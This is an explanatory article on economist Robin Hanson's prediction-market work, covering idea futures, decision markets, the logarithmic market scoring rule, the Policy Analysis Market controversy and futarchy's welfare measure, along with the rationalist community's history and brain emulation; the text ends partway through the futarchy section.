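# Robin Hanson on futarchy and the age of em, and why rationalists disagree about him

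## Robin Hanson, the rationalist community and the basic ideas

Robin Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. Outside academic economics, people know him mainly for two ideas, futarchy and the age of em.

Futarchy is a form of government in which voters, through elected representatives, choose the country's goals and define them as a numerical measure of national welfare. Traders in betting markets then estimate whether each proposed policy would raise or lower that measure, and the government adopts the policies that market prices indicate would raise it.

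The age of em is Hanson's forecast of an economy run by "ems", his word for software copies of particular human brains. He argues that because an employer could copy a good worker like a computer file, ems would come to do almost all the work, for wages that barely cover the cost of running them.

Both ideas have admirers and detractors among the rationalists, a loose community of bloggers and readers who try to reason better about uncertain questions. This split is odd because the community grew out of a blog that Hanson helped start, and its members share much of his vocabulary and many of his habits of argument.

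### From physics to economics

Before turning to economics, Hanson took a degree in physics at the University of California at Irvine in 1981, then master's degrees in physics and in the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago. In 1984 he left Chicago for Silicon Valley to work on artificial intelligence. According to his curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, he spent five years on machine learning at the aerospace company Lockheed and about four more on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center. Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

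On the side he worked with Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents before the World Wide Web existed. Its designers hoped to improve public debate by making criticism easy to find, so that readers of a bad argument could quickly reach the rebuttal. Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that around 1988 he began to doubt this would be enough and to wonder what else might work. He settled on letting people bet on disputed questions. His interest in markets therefore grew out of a concern about public debate, some five years before he had any formal training in economics.

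He got that training at the California Institute of Technology, where he studied social science from 1993 to 1997. One of the four puzzles in his dissertation was why people keep disagreeing with one another, and he returned to it in later papers, including *Are Disagreements Honest?*, written with the economist Tyler Cowen. After two years working on health policy at Berkeley, he joined George Mason in 1999 and has taught there since. He also held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects, until it closed in 2024.

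Besides markets and ems, Hanson has published on medical spending, the origin of life and the apparent absence of aliens. According to the April 2022 citation counts on his curriculum vitae, his three most cited items all concern the design or promise of prediction markets, with between 402 and 557 citations each. His main paper on futarchy had 161 and his book on ems had 151. His academic standing thus owes more to his work on how betting markets function than to either of the proposals that rationalists argue about.

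### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality. Its *About* page lists overconfidence and wishful thinking as targets, along with the bias of believing that one has already corrected for them. A few dozen people contributed, but Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to the blog to teach people to reason better. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces this aim to a mailing list he founded around 2001, where he grew frustrated with how badly people reasoned. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. He then worked alone on AI safety for a time, made less progress than he wanted, and decided that he first had to teach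 people the reasoning skills the work required. Hanson, by contrast, had spent the same years asking which institutions would get good answers out of ordinary, biased people, but the two projects shared a blog comfortably enough.

In November and December 2008, the two men also argued publicly, in a series of posts, over whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of lesswrong.com to December 10, during that exchange.

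Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new community blog where readers could publish posts and vote on one another's. He seeded it with the posts now known as the Sequences, which he had already published at a rate of about one a day. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog and has remained so, except for a period in 2012 and 2013 when Hanson brought in three co-writers to free up time for a book.

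It is hard to reconstruct what early readers learned from the Sequences, because so much of it came to seem obvious to them. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known early contributors, tried to do so in Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014). He had read the posts after finishing a philosophy degree with high honors, and he remembered being "shocked and excited" by material that later looked to him like a well-written introductory course. His main example is the idea that beliefs come in degrees, so that a person can hold a view and act on it without being certain of it. Alexander credits that lesson to the Overcoming Bias years, before LessWrong existed.

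Around 2013 many of the leading writers, including Alexander, moved to their own blogs, and the name "rationalist" came to cover this scattered network. Activity on LessWrong declined until 2017, when, according to LessWrong, a team led by Oliver Habryka took over the site and rebuilt it.

Hanson is a founder of the rationalist community in the sense that he helped create the blog where it began and wrote much of what its first members read. But Yudkowsky's writing drew in the later, larger readership, and many rationalists probably met Hanson's ideas only afterward, as the views of a respected and rather eccentric thinker close to the community.

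### Reading a price as a probability

The habit of holding beliefs in degrees leads directly to Hanson's favorite tool, the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a city is building a bridge, and people can trade a contract that pays $1 if the bridge opens by June 30 and nothing otherwise. The contract is selling for 40 cents.

Someone who thinks the bridge has a 40 percent chance of opening on time has no reason to trade, because by that estimate the contract will return 40 cents on average, which is what it costs. An engineer who has seen the construction schedule and puts the chance at 60 percent values the contract at 60 cents. If she buys 100 contracts at 40 cents each, she pays $40 and will either collect $100, for a gain of $60, or collect nothing and lose her $40. By her estimate, her expected gain is 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 =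 $20. In general, a trader who believes the probability is *p* expects to make *p* minus the price, in dollars, on each contract bought.

Her buying also raises the price. Once she has bought from everyone willing to sell at 40 cents, she has to offer 45 to find more sellers, and then 50. She stops when the price reaches 60 cents, where her expected gain is zero. A pessimist who puts the chance at 25 percent can sell the contract at 40 cents, taking the money now and promising to pay $1 if the bridge opens, and expect to keep 15 cents on each one. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can therefore expect to profit by pushing it toward their own estimate, and those who turn out to be mistaken lose money. If trading settles at 55 cents, an onlooker who knows nothing about bridges can take 55 percent as a fair summary of what the traders know.

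The price only approximates a probability. The engineer may have only $50 to spend, or may dislike risk, and so stop buying before the price reaches her estimate. If savings accounts pay 5 percent interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year should sell today for about 95 cents. And in a market with only a handful of traders, the price may reflect little more than the last trader's mood.

The engineer also needs someone to trade against. Every dollar she wins comes from another trader, so people who suspect she is better informed will sensibly stay out. If they all do, she has nobody to trade with and her knowledge never reaches the price. Sports betting and stock trading avoid this problem because plenty of people trade for fun or for reasons of their own, but few people would bet on bridge construction for pleasure. Hanson therefore gave much attention to subsidies, which pay informed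 people to trade on dull but important questions. George Mason University's short biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, describes him as the first person to write in detail about creating and subsidizing markets for this purpose.

In *My Best Idea*, Hanson traces the theory that speculative prices gather scattered information to work published between 1889 and 1900, and the supporting data to studies from the 1930s. In 2008 the journal *Science* published *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, which he signed with Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and other leading economists. His own contribution was to tie market contracts to decisions, so that a trade counts only if a particular policy goes ahead. Futarchy depends on this step, so a reader can accept the theory about prices and still reject futarchy.

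### Copying a brain

Hanson's em forecast depends on whole-brain emulation, a technology that does not exist, in which a computer would run a model of a particular scanned brain so that it behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give the standard account in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report that followed a May 2007 workshop at Oxford, which Hanson attended. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causal processes behind those results.

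Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style closely, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Hanson's ems are emulations, so they would have the skills and memories of the people scanned, and would presumably object to the same things.

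His forecast also relies on a hypothesis, stated by Sandberg and Bostrom, that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would only need to know what its parts are, how they connect and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbors, much as a person can copy a book in a language he can't read. If so, engineers could create human-level minds in software without a theory of intelligence; otherwise, emulation would have to wait until scientists understood how the mind works.

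To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices some tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Software would then follow every neuron, and every synapse (a junction where one neuron signals to another), from slice to slice, with people correcting its mistakes. The scan would show the wiring but little about how the parts behave, so researchers would also need cell models, which are equations for how each type of neuron adds up its inputs and fires, how strong each synapse is, and how that strength changes with experience. They would have to infer much of this from structure, because no known method can record all the neurons of a large living brain at once. Finally, the model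 would need a computer to run on. Research teams have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, though with greatly simplified neurons. Memory and the links between chips limit these simulations more than arithmetic speed does.

Nobody has done this for a human being. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, people have fully checked 104 neurons. Complete maps exist only for small animals. In September 2026 a collaboration led by the Janelia Research Campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.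 A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and they write that modeling it "remains out of reach".

Even for the fly, a wiring map is some way short of an emulation. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, had earlier led a team that built a crude working model from a female fly's wiring. They gave every neuron identical properties and adjusted only the overall strength of the synapses. The model agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental checks, mostly on feeding and grooming, which suggests that wiring alone accounts for much of what a fly does.

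After the male map appeared, hobbyists connected it to video games and robots. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) takes its title from a demonstration in which the virtual fly had been trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. The map records how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive or what electrical properties each cell has.

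## 1988 to 2003: from betting on science to decision markets

Hanson's doubts about Xanadu soon led him to propose what he called idea futures. Hanson (1996), in *Idea Futures*, dates the proposal to the fall of 1988 and mentions that he later found similar suggestions in several earlier publications. Just as corn futures are in effect bets on what corn will cost in some later month, idea futures are bets on how a current scientific controversy will turn out.

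Hanson presented his scheme for betting on science at a conference on gambling in London in the summer of 1990. *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) opens with the complaint that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by impressing the insiders of the day. Being able to say "I told you so", he wrote, does little for someone who never got tenure. One of his examples was the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s.

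Hanson imagined Wegener opening a betting market on his theory and offering a small bet at odds of one to four, which implies a 20 percent chance that he was right. Geologists who called the theory impossible could then have risked their own money betting against him until the price fell closer to zero. If they had ridiculed the theory without betting, the public estimate would have stayed at 20 percent.

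### How idea futures would work

In the basic contract, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. Someone who expects a dry Monday buys the pair, keeps the second coupon and sells the first. A price of $3.20 for the rain coupon implies a 32 percent chance of rain.

People can bet on a scientific claim as they would on rain, but somebody has to decide who won. In Hanson's scheme, an author words the claim, and a judging organization agrees in advance to rule on it by a set date. Traders who distrust one judge can buy the same claim under another. Judges may also give partial verdicts, so that a coupon pays, say, 98 percent of its full value.

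The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, which gives traders a reason to sell once the answer has become obvious. Many markets would be too small to pay a judge at all, and for these Hanson proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose a market holds $10, its rules let the judge take at most 10 percent, and the judge charges $5. The organizers gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they lose, every coupon becomes worthless and no judge is needed. If they win, the $5 fee is 10 percent of the pot, so they can pay the judge. A coupon is worth the same on average as before, and traders in a small market still face the possibility that a judge will rule on the question.

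Hanson also thought betting markets could pay for research. In one of his scenarios, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. It subsidizes a market on whether the mass exceeds a certain threshold, so it doesn't have to judge which scientists are promising. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement and concludes that the chance is at most 0.1 percent, while the market price is still 4 percent. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, waits for other people to accept it, and sells its bets after the price has dropped to 0.7 percent, making $400,000.

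### Objections, and Hanson's replies

Most of the 1990 paper consists of more than thirty objections and Hanson's answers to them. Some of the answers are short. Rich people would have more influence, but only by risking their money, and careless ones would lose it. Vague claims would cause disputes, so a market could allow the verdict "too vague to judge."

Time is a harder problem, because a bet on whether the universe is infinite might take centuries to settle. Hanson pointed out that people buy forty-year bonds without planning to hold them for forty years. He estimated that the price of a question likely to take ten years would move by about 1.5 percent a day, much as stock prices do, which is enough to interest speculators. He conceded that on slower questions a trader who is right may wait decades for a small return, and may prefer to put the money elsewhere. This weakens the Wegener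 example he used to argue for the market, since geologists who backed Wegener in 1915 would have waited some fifty years, and the market would have rewarded these early supporters least.

Another objection is that betting can give people a reason to do harm. If strangers can bet on how long a person will live, one of them may commit murder to collect. Hanson replied that nobody can change a fact of nature, so most scientific bets carry no such danger. He added that people already accept a similar risk in stock markets, since someone could bet against the maker of Tylenol and then poison the pills. He would restrict betting only on the rare claims where the danger seemed especially high.

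The journal *Social Epistemology* published the paper in 1995 with comments by Arthur Diamond, Stephen Dukes and David Levy. Diamond said he could not see how a donor would distribute money through such a market. Hanson answered that the donor would fund an automated trader, which always offers to buy and sell. Anyone who learned something new could profit by trading with it, even if nobody else took part. The automated trader's bankroll is thus an "information prize", which many people can share according to how much and how early each contributed.

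Dukes had compared idea futures with commodity futures and doubted that thousands of small, unusual contracts could support an exchange. Hanson thought they should be compared with grants and ordinary prizes instead, because a sponsor would pay for each market directly. Most of the objections he had heard, he argued, applied equally to prizes. He conceded that nobody knew whether the better incentives would justify the work of wording claims, judging them and following the prices.

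The trials were small. Outside Britain the law prohibited such bets, so in 1990 Hanson proposed a game played for "bragging rights" instead of money, though he admitted that this made the incentives suspect. His Foresight Institute profile credits him as a principal architect of the first market within a company, at Xanadu in 1990, and of the first on the web, the Foresight Exchange, which opened in 1994. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports that Hanson's paper inspired economists at the Stockholm School of Economics to run a market on which published psychology findings would fail when other researchers repeated the experiments.

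### The step of 1996

While studying at Caltech, Hanson learned the standard way of calculating what information is worth. Suppose a company can launch a product that has a 40 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $5 million. On average, a launch earns 0.4 × $10 million − 0.6 × $5 million = $1 million, so the company goes ahead. If it could find out beforehand whether the product would succeed, it would launch only if the answer was yes, and would make 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million on average. The information is therefore worth $3 million. If the company had already signed a contract to launch, the information would be worth nothing, because it could no longer change what the company did.

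Hanson recalls on Overcoming Bias that around 1996 he realized betting markets could probably add the most value by estimating the outcomes of particular choices. Until then he had thought mainly about topics in the news, where a good forecast is interesting but may not change anyone's plans.

Hanson posted the idea on April 25, 1996. In *Policy Markets*, he used that year's presidential election as his example. Some people would bet on whether the United States would go to war in the next presidential term, with their bets called off if Bill Clinton lost. Others would bet on the same question, with their bets called off if he won. Voters could then compare the two prices, the first estimating the chance of war under Clinton and the second the chance under his opponent.

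To avoid the paperwork of canceling bets, Hanson suggested an equivalent set of four contracts, each paying $1 in only one case: Clinton and war, Clinton and no war, no Clinton and war, or no Clinton and no war. Suppose "Clinton and war" costs 6 cents and "Clinton and no war" costs 54 cents. Together they pay $1 if Clinton wins and cost 60 cents, so the estimated chance of war given a Clinton victory is 6/60, or 10 percent. If the two contracts for a Clinton defeat cost 8 and 32 cents, the estimated chance of war in that case is 8/40, or 20 percent. Dividing this way removes the effect of Clinton's 60 percent chance of winning, so a voter can compare the two estimates regardless of who is ahead.

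In 1999 Hanson published the idea as "Decision Markets" in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In his summary of the article, the information revolution had made it far easier to find out what other people have said, but not much easier to find out what they know. When early prediction market enthusiasts came to him for advice, he usually pitched decision markets, which usually drove them away because they wanted markets on elections and the news.

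### Dump the CEO

The day after his first posting, Hanson added an example he has used ever since. *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* starts from the problem that chief executives are hard to remove. They often choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them, and no single shareholder gains enough from a change to pay for a campaign. Hanson proposed a special market in each company's stock, where the exchange would cancel every trade if the CEO did not step down within a year.

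The example is clearest with two markets, one for each decision. Suppose Ana buys a share from Ben for $112 in the market where trades count only if the CEO goes, and Carla buys one from Dev for $100 in the market where trades count only if the CEO stays. The exchange holds the money and the shares until the board decides. If the board dismisses the CEO, Ana gets her share and Ben gets his $112, while Carla gets her $100 back and Dev gets his share back. If the CEO stays, Carla's purchase goes through and Ana's is reversed.

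Ana therefore only needs to estimate what the share would be worth if the board acted, not whether it will act. If the CEO leaves and the share later trades at $120, she gains $8, and if it trades at $105, she loses $7. Carla makes the same calculation assuming the CEO stays.

If the board of a company with 50 million shares sees a gap of $12 a share, investors with money at risk expect the firm to be worth $600 million more under a different CEO. CEOs usually explain away a bad year by saying their company is different from its rivals, and they dismiss unhappy shareholders as ill-informed. Hanson thought both excuses would be harder to make against such a price, and that directors who ignored it might fear a lawsuit. He wanted the gap to be large and lasting before anyone acted on it, and he noted that the market would give no signal without trading.

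His 1996 version had only the market for a departure, and he compared its price with the ordinary share price. That comparison understates the difference, because the ordinary price already reflects the chance that the CEO will leave. If traders put that chance at 25 percent, the ordinary share should sell for about 0.25 × $112 + 0.75 × $100 = $103, and the board would see a gap of $9 instead of $12.

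The gap can also mislead. If traders expect the board to act on news the traders haven't yet seen, the price in the dismissal market will partly reflect that news. This is called decision selection bias. Hanson says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he considered it from the start and discussed it in a talk in October 1999.

Nobody has built the dump-the-CEO market. Hanson would have created one for every public company in the Fortune 500 if he had had the money, according to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014). FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* (2026) attributes its absence partly to a shortage of trading, weak incentives and uncertainty about cause and effect. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, used its own software to forecast the share prices of eight large firms with and without a change of CEO. It forecast that Boeing's share price in August 2029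 would be $271 if the board kept the CEO and $248 if it replaced him, but likely prices under the present CEO ranged from $144 to $458. These are one company's forecasts, not market prices, but they suggest that a board might often face a small gap between two very uncertain numbers.

### The market scoring rule

Having few traders is an even bigger problem for decision markets than for ordinary ones, because each option needs its own market and traders know that the exchange will cancel many of their trades. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed a solution called the market scoring rule, an automated trader that always quotes a price and can lose only a limited amount.

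It builds on an older method for getting an honest forecast from one person. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives probability *r* to the event that happens receives *b* × ln(*r*) plus a fixed sum, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* sets the size of the stakes. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60 percent expects the highest payment by reporting exactly 60 percent.

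Hanson's version lets anyone replace the current forecast, provided they accept the payment due on the new forecast and cover the payment due on the old one. Someone who raises the probability of the eventual outcome from 50 to 62 percent earns *b* × ln(0.62/0.50), and someone who lowers it loses money by the same formula. Because each newcomer pays off the previous forecaster, the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last, however many people take part in between.

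The same rule can take the form of a shop that sells shares. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If *q*₁ is the number of shares sold on outcome 1, *q*₂ the number sold on outcome 2, and so on up to outcome *n*, the shop keeps a running total:

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of a share in outcome *i* is exp(*qᵢ*/*b*) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices always add up to $1.

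Suppose the contract on whether a bridge opens on time has *b* set at 100, and both outcomes start at 50 cents. Before anyone trades, C is 100 × ln 2, or $69.315. If a trader buys 50 shares in "opens on time", C rises to 100 × ln(exp(0.5) + 1), or $97.408, so she pays the difference of $28.09, an average of about 56 cents a share. Her purchase raises the price to about 62 cents, and the next 50 shares would cost $33.92 and raise it to 73 cents. If the bridge opens on time, her 50 shares pay $50 and she makes $21.91, the same amount the scoring rule would have paid her for moving the forecast.

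The formula limits the sponsor's loss. C starts at *b* × ln(*n*), so by the end the shop has taken in C minus that amount, and it owes $1 on each share sold in the winning outcome. C is never smaller than that number of shares, because the sum inside the logarithm includes the term for the winning outcome. The loss therefore cannot exceed *b* × ln(*n*), or about $69 for this market. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the same limit for any market that starts with no shares sold.

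The sponsor has to decide how much to pay for accuracy. An engineer who puts the bridge's chances at 60 percent would buy about 41 shares before the price reached her estimate, and she would expect to earn about $2, hardly enough to justify spending an evening studying the construction schedule. Raising *b* to 10,000 would increase her expected earnings to about $200, but the sponsor could then lose up to $6,931.

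Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that under the logarithmic version, a conditional bet doesn't change the estimated chance of its condition. For example, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the estimated chance of rain on Monday. No other scoring rule guarantees this when there are three or more possible outcomes. In a decision market, people can therefore bet on what a company would be worth if it dismissed its CEO without changing the estimated chance of dismissal.

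Hanson also showed that a sponsor who pays for markets on a set of separate events can cover every combination of them at no extra cost. But thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations, and he left open how to keep the computing manageable. Other designers have widely adopted the rule, and *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) calls it the most common market maker of its type.

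### The Policy Analysis Market

From 2001 to 2003 Hanson was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market, which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed with two private partners. He described the design in a 2003 paper with Charles Polk, Takashi Ishikida and John Ledyard, who had been one of his dissertation advisers. Traders would have bought and sold contracts online on events in the Middle East, including combinations of events.

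The project gave Hanson a chance to apply conditional contracts to military policy. In his June 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, he set out four contracts on whether the United States moves troops and whether war follows, and invited the audience to compare the chance of war if troops move with the chance if they don't. He gave the dismissal of a CEO as another use of the method.

On July 28, 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, denounced the project at a news conference. The Washington Times (2003) reported that trading was to begin on October 1 and that at least 10,000 traders would be able to take part by January. It reported that traders could profit from predicting events such as a North Korean missile attack, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the head of the Palestinian Authority. Wyden accused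 the government of "encouraging people to bet on and make money from atrocities and terrorist attacks".

The senators also objected to the cost. According to Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), they said the Pentagon had already spent almost $750,000 and was due to receive another $8 million. The market was part of a larger program, Terrorism Information Awareness, which Wyden was already trying to shut down, so it faced opposition before anyone looked at its design.

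The Pentagon canceled it the next morning. That day Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in a speech that terrorists themselves would be able to bet. The speech appears in the Congressional Record as *Trading in Death* (2003). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told senators "I share your shock at this kind of program", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. He also defended DARPA as "brilliantly imaginative" in places where the government wanted it to be imaginative.

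Daschle's complaint was a version of the objection about harm that Hanson had answered in 1990. Hanson had replied that people cannot change the facts that most scientific bets concern, and that only the rare dangerous claim needs restricting. An assassination contract is a very clear example of a dangerous claim, so by his own standard the critics had a point about such contracts. The objection is much weaker against a market on whether moving troops would make war more likely, because no ordinary trader could influence the outcome.

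In a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times (2003), DARPA itself asked whether people would keep trading once the authorities began using the market to prevent attacks. Someone who learns of a plot might buy contracts that pay if the attack takes place. If the rising price leads the police to stop the attack, the trader loses the whole stake and has little reason to trade on such information again. Conditional contracts would partly solve this problem, since the exchange could refund such bets whenever the authorities acted on the warning.

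The affair also prompted a test of whether these markets need real money. After the cancellation, the economist Justin Wolfers argued that they did, as Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, bet Wolfers a bottle of wine that it would do as well as a real-money one. They entered both markets in a forecasting contest with 1,947 individuals, covering more than 200 American football games. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money one eighth. Football has plenty of well-informed fans who predict for fun, so the result may not carry over to obscure questions about foreign governments. But it does weaken the doubts Hanson expressed in 1990 about the incentives in playing for bragging rights.

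Hanson concluded that the project was cancelled because of poor information, and his 2005 paper on the press coverage was titled *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*. In a note for Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, he wrote that the uproar had helped start the prediction-market industry and had helped him get tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked that senators had denounced him. In 2006 the journal *Public Choice* published his article "Designing Real Terrorism Futures".

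## 2000 to 2013: the futarchy proposal in detail

The decision markets that Hanson described in the 1990s were only advisory, so directors or voters could look at the prices and still do as they pleased. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) sets out a form of government in which the prices would have legal force. He named it futarchy "for no particular reason".

Hanson put the paper online in 2000, but the *Journal of Political Philosophy* did not publish it until June 2013. In the meantime he kept adding design issues. An early version had 26, according to his publication list, the September 2000 text has 31, and the October 2007 text has 33. Yudkowsky, one of the first critics, worried on a mailing list in August 2000 that "one wild-eyed millionaire" could wreck the system. In his reply, Hanson asked him to read the paper before criticizing it.

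The 2000 version went beyond government, opening with Hanson's argument that betting markets should partly replace universities and the news media as the sources ordinary people rely on for abstract questions about politics and economics. By 2007 he had dropped that opening, and he acknowledged that no study had directly compared market estimates with those of academic-style institutions.

### Three assumptions

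Hanson writes that futarchy looks attractive to anyone who accepts three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institution for gathering it, and that people can tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact. In speculative markets, which include stock exchanges and betting markets, people buy in the hope of selling later at a profit.

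Hanson is concerned with cases where a democracy adopts a policy that hurts most of its voters, even though somebody knew its effects or could have found them out. The voters would have rejected the policy had they known its effects too. He first cites evidence of how little voters know. Only 29 percent of American adults could name their congressman, and 24 percent could identify the First Amendment. In surveys from the 1990s, 52 percent thought astrology had some scientific truth and 80 percent thought the government was hiding its knowledge of aliens.

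Hanson admits that voter ignorance does not settle the matter, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large electorate and a well-informed minority can swing an election. He quotes the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who found American opinion stable and sensible on most domestic questions. His better evidence concerns mistakes that run in one direction and so do not cancel. Economists worry less than the public about foreign aid and corporate downsizing, and more about slow productivity growth. Toxicologists see less danger in chemicals than the public does. Better-educated people lean toward the experts' views, and differences in age, income or ideology do not explain why. Yet governments often follow the public rather than the experts on tariffs and immigration.

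This is good evidence that voters hold mistaken views and that governments act on them, but weaker evidence that missing information is the main problem. A sugar import quota, for example, may survive because growers know exactly what it is worth to them and lobby for it. Hanson also attributes an important part of the gap between rich and poor countries to policies that experts knew were bad, but he doesn't estimate how large a part. He argues that if democracy's worst problem is something other than missing information, futarchy could still be worth having as long as it didn't make that problem much worse.

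He supports the claim about markets with direct comparisons to other forecasters. Betting markets on presidential elections came closer than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons (about 76 percent). Traders at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. The price of orange juice futures improved on government forecasts of Florida's weather. In laboratory experiments, as few as four people trading $4 over four minutes pooled what they knew.

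One study of election markets suggests why traders could beat polls of the same fallible public. Traders generally expected their favorite candidate to win, but prices depended heavily on a smaller group who posted offers for others to accept. These traders invested twice as much and made one-sixth as many errors.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that the comparison with polls was unfair, because a poll is a snapshot of opinion on the day and not a forecast. The other comparisons mostly concern questions that resolve within months, whereas futarchy needs prices for the state of a country over decades. Hanson himself names two places where speculative markets may go wrong: bets on long shots, and long-term movements in the price of whole markets, such as stock bubbles. A contract on a nation's welfare resembles the second much more than it resembles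 a horse race.

Hanson's defense is that no other institution does better. Neither professors nor reporters as a group consistently warned of the dot-com bubble. Even if he is right, it may be that no one can usefully price such contracts. Paul Hewitt, whose critique Hanson quotes in *Hewitt on Futarchy*, doubted that traders could forecast a welfare measure built on twenty or more years of future statistics.

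Decision markets had even less of a record. The nearest precedent was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange. In 1996, people could combine its prices to estimate each party's vote share against different opposing nominees. Throughout the campaign, traders expected some other Republican to do better against Clinton than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee. Dole lost, but nobody can check how the others would have done.

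The assumption about measuring welfare matters because somebody has to settle the bets. Hanson thinks it reasonably clear that Swedes are on average more satisfied with their lives than Ethiopians, even if nobody could tell a random Ethiopian what to have for lunch. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, leaves out a great deal, but economists already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest those policies raise GDP. Hanson argues that these economists should also accept policies that market prices suggest would raise it. If a study is convincing, traders will have read it and bet accordingly, and if they still disagree with it, they probably have good reasons.

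That argument works well against economists who trust growth statistics, but does little for people who distrust both statistics and markets. It also relies on an easy comparison. Sweden and Ethiopia differ greatly, whereas a futarchy would compare two possible futures of the same country that differ by one law. Traders don't need to observe that difference directly. They need only a measure that is usually higher when people are better off, but this has to remain true while every new law is designed to raise the measure.

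### The welfare measure

Elected representatives would write the welfare measure, which Hanson calls GDP+, and amend it by passing bills. Choosing and overseeing it would be most of their job. In Hanson's simplest version, each year's score is the square root of GDP, so an extra billion dollars counts for more when a country is poor than when it is rich.

A slightly more complicated version divides people into groups by region, ethnicity, age or income, and adds up the square root of each group's output. Suppose a country has two regions. If one produces 16 units and the other 36, the country scores 4 + 6 = 10. If each produces 26, total output is the same, but the score is about 10.2. The legislature can therefore express a preference for equality through its choice of groups, and can favor a group by giving it more weight.

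Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, happiness and even "cultural prowess" to the welfare measure. For something hard to quantify, such as the beauty of city centers, Hanson suggests asking many independent commissions to rank cities around the world and using the median ranking. The measure can also include foreigners. For illustration, he gives a weight of 10 percent to any person anywhere and 50 percent to allies, possible children and likely migrants. Two countries could make a treaty by each agreeing to give the other's welfare some weight in its own measure.

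The measure discounts future years by a few percent a year. At 3 percent, a year two decades away counts 55 percent as much as the present one, and a year five decades away counts 23 percent as much. The sum never ends, so government agencies would have to keep calculating welfare under every definition that representatives had ever adopted. Hanson therefore suggests averaging the scores of the next twenty years and adding a weighted term for welfare as the law defines it at that point. A simpler method combines this year's score with total welfare as the law will define it next year. Under either method, the value of a bet depends partly on how later politicians define welfare.

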